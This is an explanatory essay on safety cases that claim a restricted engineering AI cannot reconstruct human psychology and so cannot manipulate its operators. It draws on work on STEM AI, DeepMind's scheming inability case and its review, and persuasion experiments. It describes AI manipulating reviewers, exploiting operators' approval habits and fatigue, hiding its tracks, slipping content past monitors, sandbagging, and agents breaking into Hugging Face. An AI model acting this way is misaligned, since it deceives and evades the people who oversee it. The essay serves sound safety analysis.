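# Can a safety argument show that a restricted AI is unable to reconstruct human psychology?

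## What is the argument, and why would a designer want it?

Some researchers have proposed making advanced AI safer by keeping it ignorant of people. Developers would train the AI on a limited domain, such as mathematics, science or engineering, and deliberately leave out material about humans. An AI trained this way is a *restricted system*. It could design a turbine but would not know what the turbine's operators believe, want or fear.

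Suppose a company trains an AI only on engineering problems whose solutions ordinary software can check, such as load calculations, circuit layouts and simulated airflow. The AI proposes a design, and an operator reads it and decides whether to build it. If someone asks the designers how they know the AI won't talk an operator into approving something harmful, they answer that it can't, because it doesn't know what people are like. They argue that flattering, frightening or misleading someone takes some idea of how that person will react, and that the AI never had a chance to form one.

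A designer would want this argument mainly because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Even an AI with bad goals would fail at manipulation if it had no *human model*. A human model is any internal representation that lets the AI predict what people believe, want or do, even if nobody has labelled it as being about people. The obvious worry is *reconstruction*, in which the AI works out facts about human psychology from indirect evidence, without ever seeing them stated.

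### Why leave people out?

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that an ordinary language model's training data probably include a large literature on manipulating people, from social psychology to the frameworks that intelligence services use. They also treat theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and predict behaviour from them, as essential to any manipulation attack. Removing that ability should therefore make the attack fail.

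The fullest case for doing so is older. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to put more work into AI designs that do without human models. They had in mind mainly the models that designers build in on purpose, for instance by training an AI to predict which outcomes people will approve of. (The definition above is broader, because a safety argument also has to cover human models that nobody intended.)

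Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make audits less reliable. Suppose an AI has designed the mass transit system for a new city, and its developers aren't sure that the AI is safe. They run it in isolation on data for a made-up city, then on data for stranger made-up cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must now decide whether to go ahead with the real city. Kumar and Garrabrant think this decision depends heavily on whether the AI models humans. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to the reviewers is probably good, but if it does, the design may look good partly because the AI knows what reviewers like. Reviewers can't tell which is the case, because they would have to rely on the same judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy.

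Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate design in ten is good and every good one passes review. If bad designs pass 5% of the time, a design that has passed is good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. If the AI knows its reviewers well enough that bad designs pass 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%, so passing the same review is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

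Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't completely solve this problem. Developers who reject a design that looks flawed, debug the AI and try again are selecting for a version that fools them. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, whereas an AI with a human model can optimise for approval every time it produces an output.

The same reasoning applies to conduct as well as designs. An AI that can infer what mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook can more easily hide its activity, break into secured computers and manipulate its operators. Kumar and Garrabrant think that, in the space of possible designs, an AI that models humans is very close to one that manipulates them, so a modest error in building the first could produce the second.

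They worry about errors in general, too. Developers might have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, say by flipping a sign so that the AI minimises what they meant it to maximise. If the objective was solving puzzles, the result is a system that avoids solving puzzles. If the objective was satisfying human preferences, the result is a system that works against people and has detailed information about what they care about. An AI that accurately encodes human values also gives outsiders something to threaten when they want to extort concessions from it. (Two further worries get less weight: a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts goal-directed creatures might grow goal-directed parts of its own.)

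This approach requires someone to translate a useful task into a specification that makes no reference to people, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it isn't obvious how to do this. They add that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them.

Another, blunter objection appears in a comment on *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. The entry describes an AI closely similar to the restricted system. It understands material objects and technology extremely well but models minds only through an approved class of models. The commenter doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness, and found it hard to picture an AI that its developers had more or less under control until it began thinking about people. The commenter thought such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble in some other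 way.

That reply seems right against anyone who relies on the AI's ignorance alone for safety. It weakens the 2019 case less, because there ignorance mostly limits the harm after something else has gone wrong.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Meanwhile, they use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a neural network's internal computation, to make sure that the model's computation concerns only those problems.

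The proposal relies heavily on tools for inspecting the model. Hubinger thinks it likely that the best-performing STEM AIs, at the limit of training, would be hostile in effect, because a wide range of goals give a system reason to acquire resources and influence at people's expense. The choice of training data doesn't prevent that. He hopes that inspection will, and that it will be easier in a model that doesn't represent humans.

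Limiting the model to considering things inside the sandbox isn't enough either, since it could still create another model that considers things outside the sandbox. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search is "myopic", so that it judges outputs by a fixed standard and ignores their later consequences. He leaves open which approach is correct.

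Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could be very useful, because protein folding and nanotechnology need no knowledge of people and progress there could be worth more than anything else an advanced AI might do. But it can't do alignment research. That research is about getting AI systems to do what humans want, and a STEM AI's safety comes from not thinking about humans. Hubinger says this sets it apart from every other proposal on his list, and he fears that STEM AI could make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align. He suggests steering the system towards projects that might help alignment indirectly, such as emulating a whole brain on a computer. This is an odd remedy, because work on brain emulation would give the system a great deal of data about human brains.

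### Inability and the other arguments

Developers who wanted to deploy the engineering AI would have to persuade a regulator, or at least their own management, that it was safe enough. Other industries have a standard format for this called a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a nuclear regulator must approve the safety case before licensing anyone to build or run a plant.

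*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the format to AI catastrophes and sorts the available arguments into four types. It explains them with the example of a diamond's owner trying to show that a robber won't steal it.

- *Inability.* The robber is an infant who can't walk, so the diamond is safe even if it lies unguarded. The engineering AI couldn't manipulate an operator even if it tried.
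- *Control.* The robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. The engineering AI could manipulate an operator, but a monitor screens everything it sends.
- *Trustworthiness.* The robber is free and able, and firmly committed to obeying the law. The engineering AI could manipulate people and reliably doesn't.
- *Deference.* The owner takes the word of a security manager. A second AI, which has earned credibility as a judge of such things, vouches for the engineering AI.

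Inability is the simplest argument because it needs the fewest facts. The owner of the diamond doesn't have to know anything about the locks or the infant's character. The usual evidence for inability comes from testing whether a system can perform dangerous tasks. Clymer and colleagues rate this evidence as strong on both practicality and the confidence it can give.

They rate the inability argument weak on scalability. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as copying itself across the internet and supporting itself financially. They therefore expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually perhaps on deference. Dassanayake and colleagues expected a similar sequence for manipulation, from inability through control to trustworthiness,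 but without deference. In mid-2025 they thought that safety cases for systems at the time could still rely on inability, but that more advanced systems would need other arguments.

The usual inability argument relies on the AI being weak at nearly everything, so it stops working as the AI improves. A restricted system is an attempt to avoid this problem. The designers of the engineering AI want it to become far more capable at everything except understanding human psychology, and the safety argument rests on that one gap.

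Dassanayake and colleagues would class this as an indirect inability argument, because it shows that a needed ingredient is missing instead of showing directly that the attack fails. They consider indirect arguments weaker in general, since such arguments assume that every route to the harm needs the missing ingredient. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records a similar complaint about an argument that AI systems couldn't scheme without stealth and awareness of their situation. That argument never proved that all the risk pathways require both. The same complaint applies to the engineering AI, which might know nothing about its operators and still exploit a software flaw or produce a turbine that fails after a thousand hours.

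### Three claims that sound alike

Even for manipulation alone, "it doesn't know what people are like" can mean several things:

- The training data contained nothing about humans (the data claim).
- The system knows nothing about humans (the knowledge claim).
- The system could not find out about humans (the inability claim).

Neither step from one item on this list to the next is reliable, but designers can take both without noticing because each item seems to explain the one after it.

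*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a short note on AI systems that don't model some chosen part of reality, illustrates the gap between data and knowledge. Yudkowsky asks how one would build an AI that was very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. Because facts are connected, many simple attempts would probably produce an AI that builds something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, since having it improves the AI's other predictions. Similarly, an AI trained without a single sentence about people could develop something that works as a model of humans without being labeled as one.

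Yudkowsky's second example illustrates the difference between not knowing something and being unable to work it out. An excellent mathematician has never learned whether 333 is prime. The answer may be stored nowhere in her head, but she knows how to add up digits to test for divisibility and can multiply 3 by 111, so she can find it once she has a reason to look. A test that found no knowledge of the number 333 would have been accurate, but you could have learned almost nothing from it about what she could say a minute later.

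AI systems can also pick up new evidence while they are in use. Clymer and colleagues describe an AI that can't help make a biological weapon when its developers test it, but keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing. The engineering AI also has something like conversations with its operators, who send it requests and accept or reject its designs.

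Only the inability claim supports the conclusion that the designers want. The risk to the operator depends on what knowledge the AI can use while it is running, whether it stored that knowledge earlier or derives it on the spot. The data claim isn't necessary. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on web pages that people had written, but Clymer and colleagues judge it unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was too weak to do much with what it had learned. An audit of the training data or an inspection of the network is evidence only to the extent that it helps show what the AI could work out.

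The argument must also specify the setting in which the AI "could" do something. Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even for an AI on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A capable engineering AI with an open internet connection might learn to read psychology textbooks. Its designers could reasonably reply that it has no such connection, but restricting access is a control measure, so the safety case would then depend on that measure working.

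A designer might argue instead that the AI would have no reason to try to reconstruct human psychology. This is a claim about the AI's disposition, so it needs the same evidence as any other claim that the AI is trustworthy. Hubinger's transparency tools are meant to show what a model is thinking about, which doesn't settle what it is able to do, because a model that isn't thinking about people today may be able to start.

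## What must be shown, and to what standard?

The claim that the engineering AI could not find out about humans is still too vague to check. A regulator would want to know which facts about humans the claim covers, how the AI might learn them, what harm they would make possible and how long the claim should stay true. Safety engineers deal with this by building a claim tree, which splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them.

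Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, gave the first worked template of this kind for an inability argument about AI. They come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and their subject is cyberattacks. Their top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they get from there to test results in three steps:

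1. They list risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.
2. They replace each risk model with proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system.
3. They decide how to run the tasks and what result would count as dangerous. Here the danger sign is that the AI lets the non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier up.

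Each step needs an extra assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write into the tree as a side-claim. When they split a claim into parts, they assume the list of parts is complete. When they replace real hacking with an exercise, they assume the exercise is representative. They also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. To keep the work manageable, they test only the easiest routes to harm, since a system that can't carry out those is unlikely to carry out harder ones.

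### A tree for the engineering AI

Applied to the engineering AI, the same method gives something like this:

- For the next six months, the AI, as installed at this plant, could not cause a serious accident by influencing what its operators approve, even if it tried.
  - Such influence would require knowledge of how people in general think, of how these particular operators behave, or of the makers who judge the AI's work.
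  - The AI doesn't know enough about how people in general think.
    - Its training left no such knowledge stored in the network.
    - It can't derive such knowledge by reasoning from what it has stored.
    - It can't learn such knowledge while in use.
  - It doesn't know enough about these particular operators (with the same three sub-claims).
  - It doesn't know enough about its makers (with the same three sub-claims).
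  - All of this will stay true for the full six months.

An AI can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. General psychology includes the fact that people check less carefully when they are tired. Knowledge of a particular operator might be no more than a pattern in past decisions, for example that the night supervisor approves nearly everything that comes with a short report. An AI could pick up that pattern without knowing what a supervisor is. The pattern would still be a human model, because it lets the AI predict what a person will do.

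The branch about makers gives the designers little support. Knowing that somebody built it and reads its output gives the AI a target but doesn't help it persuade anyone. The top claim also includes the words "even if it tried", and an AI that tries to influence an operator must already represent, in some form, that something outside it accepts or rejects its designs. At most, the AI's ignorance of its makers suggests that it wouldn't think of trying, which is a claim about its disposition.

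The designers have to rule out every kind of knowledge and every way of holding it, because just one, such as the night supervisor's habit, might be enough for harm. If harm required all of them, the designers could rule out whichever was easiest. Ruling out every one takes nine claims at the lowest level. Suppose the designers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, they should be only 0.95⁹, or about 63%, sure of all nine together. The claims probably aren't independent, since the same gap in the training data would support several of them, but then the designers could say only that the figure lies between 55% and 95%. To be 95% sure of all nine under independence, they would need to be about 99.4% sure of each.

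The word "enough" also leaves a threshold unstated. Designers who follow Goemans and colleagues in starting from the easiest route to harm should worry less about an elaborate confidence trick than about an AI that learns which kinds of report get designs approved. Suppose an operator approves 50% of designs that come with a long report and 70% of those with a short one. An AI that tried both styles would need about 93 decisions on each, by a standard statistical calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An operator who makes 20 decisions a day would make all 186 in under ten days. The AI could then raise any design's chance of approval by attaching a short report. Whether that could cause a serious accident depends on what other checks the design has to pass.

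This is also why the tree needs a time period. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system. Every approval or rejection gives the engineering AI new evidence about the operators, so a claim that was true at installation could become false two weeks later even if nobody has changed the software.

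### Direct and indirect arguments

Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways to support a claim that an AI is unable to manipulate people. They consider an ordinary language model that a company uses internally and that might try to manipulate the staff.

In a *direct* argument, testers build a scenario that resembles the real workplace, give the model a reason to manipulate people and see whether it succeeds. The tests need human participants for realism and human manipulators for comparison. As an example of a pass mark, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold for overall risk, because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. By 2025, researchers had measured AI persuasion in simple settings, but according to Dassanayake and colleagues,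 nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people to reach a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight.

In an *indirect* argument, testers show that the model lacks something that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three prerequisites:

- *Situational awareness* is the model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. Existing tests cover a model's basic knowledge of itself. Dassanayake and colleagues would add tests of whether it knows the company's structure, who holds which administrative privileges and where its own weights are stored. They expect companies to build these privately, because the answers are sensitive.
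- *Strategic planning* is the ability to form a plan, adapt it after setbacks and pursue it across separate conversations.
- *Theory of mind* already has benchmarks, but they need extending to long conversations in which a model can draw information out of the other person.

A model passes if it scores below a threshold on the relevant benchmarks, with a buffer for improvements after deployment.

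The designers of the engineering AI can't use all three of these, because designing a turbine takes a lot of planning and the AI will probably be good at it. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that strength in one prerequisite can make up for weakness in another. Their example is a model with a sophisticated theory of mind and little ability to plan, which might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The engineering AI would have the opposite profile, and its good planning might compensate for a crude idea of people. Its designers would therefore have to set a stricter limit on theory of mind than they would for a model that plans badly.

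Benchmarks can show only that an AI lacks a prerequisite for manipulation, not that every route to manipulation needs it. This is why Dassanayake and colleagues rate indirect arguments, which rely on missing prerequisites, as weaker than direct ones. An indirect argument fails if someone overlooks a route that doesn't need the listed prerequisites. Overlooking a prerequisite does no damage, since an extra requirement only makes manipulation harder. A direct test is less exposed to overlooked routes because the AI can use them during the test. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore recommend direct arguments where possible, supplemented by indirect ones.

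There is now some evidence against the premise that manipulation requires theory of mind, at least as researchers usually measure it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) devised a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects that the target may care about. The persuader knows all nine, but the target starts out knowing only five. The target switches to the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but picks a different one after learning everything. So a good persuader finds out what the target knows and wants, then chooses what to disclose.

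The target in the first experiment was a program that responded only to relevant facts and volunteered nothing. When persuaders could see the program's knowledge and preferences, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of games and humans won 22%. When they had to ask for this information, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, and humans won 29%. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than the humans and disclosed about twice as many facts.

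o3 did much better when Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people playing the same role. In games where the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted, o3 won 51% and human persuaders won 34%. There were only 87 of these games, and Moore and colleagues call o3's lead significant only in the games where it could see the target's state, but 51% is far above the 7.5% they would expect from random disclosures. They think people are susceptible to rhetoric and were more forthcoming than the program. A safety case that relied on theory of mind could have cited the 6% against the program as evidence of inability, but they caution that it might partly reflect poor multi-step planning or a bad fit with such an uncooperative target.

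The experiment shows that a chance-level score on a demanding theory-of-mind test is poor evidence that a system has no human model. It doesn't show that an AI ignorant of people could persuade them. o3 was presumably trained on an enormous amount of persuasive writing, and Moore and colleagues suspect that it relies on learned associations between what people say and what they do. Such associations are a human model in the sense that matters for the engineering AI.

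### DeepMind's scheming case

The closest published test of this kind of reasoning comes from Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise the argument and take it apart. It has two premises:

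1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first premise with expert opinion about situational awareness and a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed at sabotage.

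For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found two of the stealth tests most informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks after doing something forbidden, and in the other it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor missed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, was less informative because a model could fail it simply by planning badly. The last two, of spotting a pattern in the oversight and of steering human decisions, gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In the steering test, which is the closest to what the engineering AI's designers care about, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

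The model failed most of the eleven tests of situational awareness. But nine of them tested whether it noticed that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

Their six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. For each claim, they considered how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims, that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably match top humans at stealth or situational awareness on these particular tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

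Invented numbers show how the same failure can support one claim better than another. Take the narrow claim that a model can't reliably do tasks of a certain kind. Suppose the model would fail the test 95% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it's false. Someone who started at even odds should be 83% sure of the claim after seeing a failure. Now take the broad claim that the model lacks situational awareness. A model that has it might still fail 60% of the time, say because it handles tools clumsily. The same failure then raises confidence only from 50% to 61%. (Barrett and colleagues declined to publish figures of this sort, because the inputs would be too subjective and the tests overlap.)

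Their main objection is that the tests observe behaviour, while the safety claim is that the model lacks an internal capability. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may not understand its situation, or it may understand and not act. DeepMind's tests can't distinguish these cases, and they included no inspection of the model's internals and no safeguard against deliberate underperformance. Barrett and colleagues add that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through black-box testing alone.

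The objection is stronger as a complaint about sampling than when taken literally, because the literal version would count against any claim about capability, including those people make about bridges and pilots after testing them. A few failures in one setting are weak evidence of what the model would do in other settings, especially when the failures have several plausible explanations. Barrett and colleagues want developers to provide other kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and the reasoning behind the design. The engineering AI is better off than Gemini here because its designers left out human material on purpose, which gives them a reason to expect ignorance before testing.

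Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first premise, citing two disasters that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were also accidents. They show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but that doesn't quite show that an AI could arrange one on purpose.

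The objection about situational awareness matters more for the engineering AI. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, in single sessions. In use, a model also receives instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and a memory of earlier work, which can give it situational awareness it lacked during the test. The engineering AI could learn who its operators are from the names, job titles and timestamps in the files they send it.

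DeepMind played little part in the review. It clarified the top claim before the work began and could comment on a draft, but the review doesn't report any reply to the criticisms. Phuong and colleagues had already raised several of these criticisms. They acknowledged that their tests might be too hard or too specific and that their human baselines were few and noisy, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. They limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months, a boundary that Barrett and colleagues considered too informal.

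In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* took the criticism further. Barrett and Bloomfield co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent second opinion. The team imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They tried to build RobotCorp's safety case partly on DeepMind's, but ended up relying mainly on control measures. Their table lists 18 defeaters for the combined case. Eleven concern inability, and none of those is marked as resolved. They conclude that there is "a strong case for removing the inability related branch".

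Part of the trouble was that DeepMind's argument assumed DeepMind would be overseeing the model. Customers who buy the model don't get that oversight, so the team thinks the supposed inability case was arguably a control case. They also doubt that inability arguments will keep working for the most capable systems, citing the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

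However, the same team says that an inability case with no assumptions about oversight would be very useful to companies like RobotCorp. It might be possible to make such a case for a restricted system. Barrett and colleagues noted that DeepMind's developers want their models to have many of the abilities that would undermine the safety case, including theory of mind, which makes a chatbot more helpful. The engineering AI's designers are trying to keep theory of mind out. The team's pessimism about frontier systems therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the engineering AI, though it would if strong general reasoning were enough to reconstruct human psychology.

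### Holding the engineering AI to the same standard

Barrett and colleagues would expect the engineering AI's designers to define the harm, the system and the setting before presenting any test results. DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper described it as incidents serious enough to do significant harm to humanity but left the exact threshold open, so the reviewers chose their own. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low. The definition of harm affects how ignorant of human psychology the designers must show the AI to be. The AI might need a long campaign against many people to cause a billion-dollar disaster, but it might only need to know the night supervisor's habit to get one bad turbine approved.

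The required strength of evidence should also depend on how severe the harm would be, how many people the system exposes to it and how easily someone could stop it. Designers would need to answer each defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why they accept it. The AI Security Institute adds, in its own summary of the cyber template (*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*), that confidence should fall as results approach a danger threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests measured the real ability and whether the threshold was set correctly.

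The table lists the nearest available evidence for each of the nine lowest claims. None of it is an accepted test for a restricted system.

| The AI lacks knowledge of | Stored | Derivable by reasoning | Learnable in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models | No accepted test | No accepted test |
| Particular operators | Records of what went into training | No accepted test | Persuasion games in which the target's state is hidden |
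| Its makers | Situational-awareness tests for language models | No accepted test | No accepted test; DeepMind's tests were mostly single sessions |

Even the benchmarks for stored knowledge fit badly. In the classic theory-of-mind task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look. An AI trained only on load calculations and circuit layouts would fail because it can't read the story, so its failure is hardly evidence that it has worked out nothing about its operators. Success can also mislead, because, as Moore and colleagues point out, someone can pass by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any beliefs to Sally. Testers would need to put the question in terms the AI can handle, perhaps by having it predict which of two designs an operator will reject.

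Learning in use is easier to study, because testers can let the AI work with real operators and track how well it predicts their decisions. They could also test this learning directly by rewarding a copy of the AI for every flawed design that gets past human reviewers. The copy would learn about reviewers from the rewards, so it would end up knowing more about people than the original AI. The test would still be useful, because it would measure how quickly the AI could learn. But the designers could infer little from it about a more capable version, which might learn from far fewer decisions. They would have to repeat the test for each version or return to the argument from ignorance.

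The side-claim that harmful influence requires one of the listed kinds of knowledge has no accepted test either. Goemans and colleagues faced a similar problem because they couldn't list new types of cyberattack in advance. They proposed watching for such attacks after deployment and revising the safety case if any appeared. This works less well for the engineering AI because, if it did reconstruct something about people from indirect evidence, it might influence them in ways that human manipulators don't use and monitoring isn't designed to detect. Monitoring is also a control measure, so the designers would no longer be relying on inability alone.

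The largest gap is in the column for what the AI could derive. Like the mathematician who has never considered 333, the AI might fail a test today and still find the answer once it has a reason to look. The designers could avoid this problem if they could show that the AI's training data and working inputs contain too little information about people to reconstruct human psychology, however much the AI reasons.

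## Can the amount of human information in the data set a ceiling?

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, limits how much an AI can learn about human psychology from its training data. The limit holds for any AI, however long it reasons. But for realistic training data the limit is far too high to be reassuring, and it doesn't cover everything the designers have to rule out.

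### What the ceiling counts

A *bit* is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y), the *entropy* of Y, is your uncertainty about Y before you learn X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

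Suppose an operator approves 70% of designs with a short report and 50% of those with a long one. If half the reports are short, the operator approves 60% of designs overall, and the uncertainty about any single decision is 0.971 bits. Knowing the report's length reduces this to 0.941 bits on average, so the length provides about 0.03 bits of information about the decision.

An AI that switched from long reports to short ones would get 70 out of 100 designs approved instead of 50. To do this, it only has to know which of the two styles the operator prefers, which is at most one bit of information. The number of bits an AI has about people is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do with that information.

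### Why the ceiling holds

The limit comes from a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*: processing data can't increase the information they carry about something else. Let P be the facts about people, D the training data and S the finished system. If the facts about people could reach the system only through the data, then

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; D)

To see why, we can count the information about P in D and S together in two ways. The first count is the information in D plus whatever S adds once D is known. S adds nothing, because training produced it from D without any other information about P. The second count is the information in S plus whatever D adds once S is known. The two totals are equal, and the amount D adds can't be negative, so S contains at most as much information about P as D does.

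A real system also gets human information from its designers, who choose its architecture, write its reward function and decide which trained version to keep, and from operators, who send it requests once it is running. The full ceiling is the combined human information in the training data, the designers' choices and the later inputs.

Auditors can't always find the total amount of human information in the data by measuring each source and adding up the results. Suppose one file lists approvals by operator number and another matches operator numbers to shifts. Neither file alone reveals how the night supervisor behaves, but the two together do.

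The ceiling is easy to calculate for some sources of human information. If reviewers choose one network out of 1,000 candidates, their choice conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however much they know about human nature. A long, hand-written reward function could convey far more.

The theorem is beyond dispute, but applying it requires three assumptions. First, the list of sources has to be complete, including ones that are easy to overlook, such as timestamps and error messages. Second, any random numbers used in training must have nothing to do with people, which is easy to arrange. Third, someone has to specify what people might have been like and how probable each possibility was before the AI saw any data. The inequality holds whichever probabilities they choose, but the number of bits depends on the choice.

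### Why it is so high

About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. A gigabyte of training data holds eight billion bits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that only one bit in a million has anything to do with people. The ceiling is then 8,000 bits, enough to single out about 240 people.

The 33 bits pick a person from a list, as an index number does, without describing them, so text may be a more helpful comparison for the 8,000 bits. If English text carries about one bit per character, 8,000 bits could hold some 1,300 words of advice on how to persuade people. A terabyte of data with the same fraction of human information could hold a thousand times as much.

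The AI needs only one bit of information to know the operator's preferred report style. To lower the ceiling for one gigabyte of data to one bit, the designers would have to show that less than one bit in eight billion concerns people.

A high ceiling isn't evidence that the AI knows anything dangerous. All 8,000 bits might be about doorway heights, and training might have discarded most of them. A low ceiling would be strong evidence of safety, but the designers can't get one.

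Auditors would also struggle to measure the amount of human information in the data. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note that mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, as text and engineering drawings do. One popular estimator can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at a time. With batches of 1,024 examples, an auditor using it would never report more than 10 bits, even if the true figure were 8,000, and this underestimate would make the data look safer than they are. Another estimator avoids that cap, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true amount of information.

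### What the AI could work out from general principles

Even a perfect measurement of mutual information would leave out what can be learned by computation, because mutual information counts only facts that could have been otherwise. The answer to whether 333 is prime carries zero bits, since only one answer is possible, but a mathematician who hasn't worked it out yet would still learn something from being told.

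Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and finished with superhuman skill and megabytes of learned numbers. By classical measures of information it had learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training procedure already determined the result. Finzi and colleagues think these measures are inadequate here, because having a short description of a procedure is very different from having run it for thousands of hours.

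Human psychology is partly like this, because some of it follows from what evolved social animals tend to be like. Evolution favours animals that protect their relatives, and animals that deal with each other repeatedly do better if they remember who cheated. The engineering AI might never have come across evolution, but it would probably know about queues and quality inspection. An inspector with more items than time has to skip some. An AI that knew this could infer, without any facts about humans in its training data, that a reviewer with a long backlog will miss more flaws, and it could then send its worst design at the end of a large batch.

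It is unclear how far anyone could get this way. People have known the general principles of evolution for well over a century, yet psychologists still learn most of what they know by watching people. General principles also don't reveal facts about particular people, such as that this plant's night supervisor dislikes long reports. The ceiling is therefore more useful for the branch of the safety case about particular operators than for the branch about people in general.

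Still, an AI that reasons better needs less data about people to reach the same knowledge. If it had derived 1,000 plausible ways a reviewer might make decisions, it would need only about 10 bits of evidence to pick out the right one.

### Information that only some readers can use

The ceiling can also seem too pessimistic, because it counts information that no realistic system could extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are gibberish to everyone else.

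Their alternative measure, *usable information*, depends on who is reading. It starts with a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader's uncertainty about Y is the smallest average error that any method in V can achieve when predicting it, where the error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

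Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

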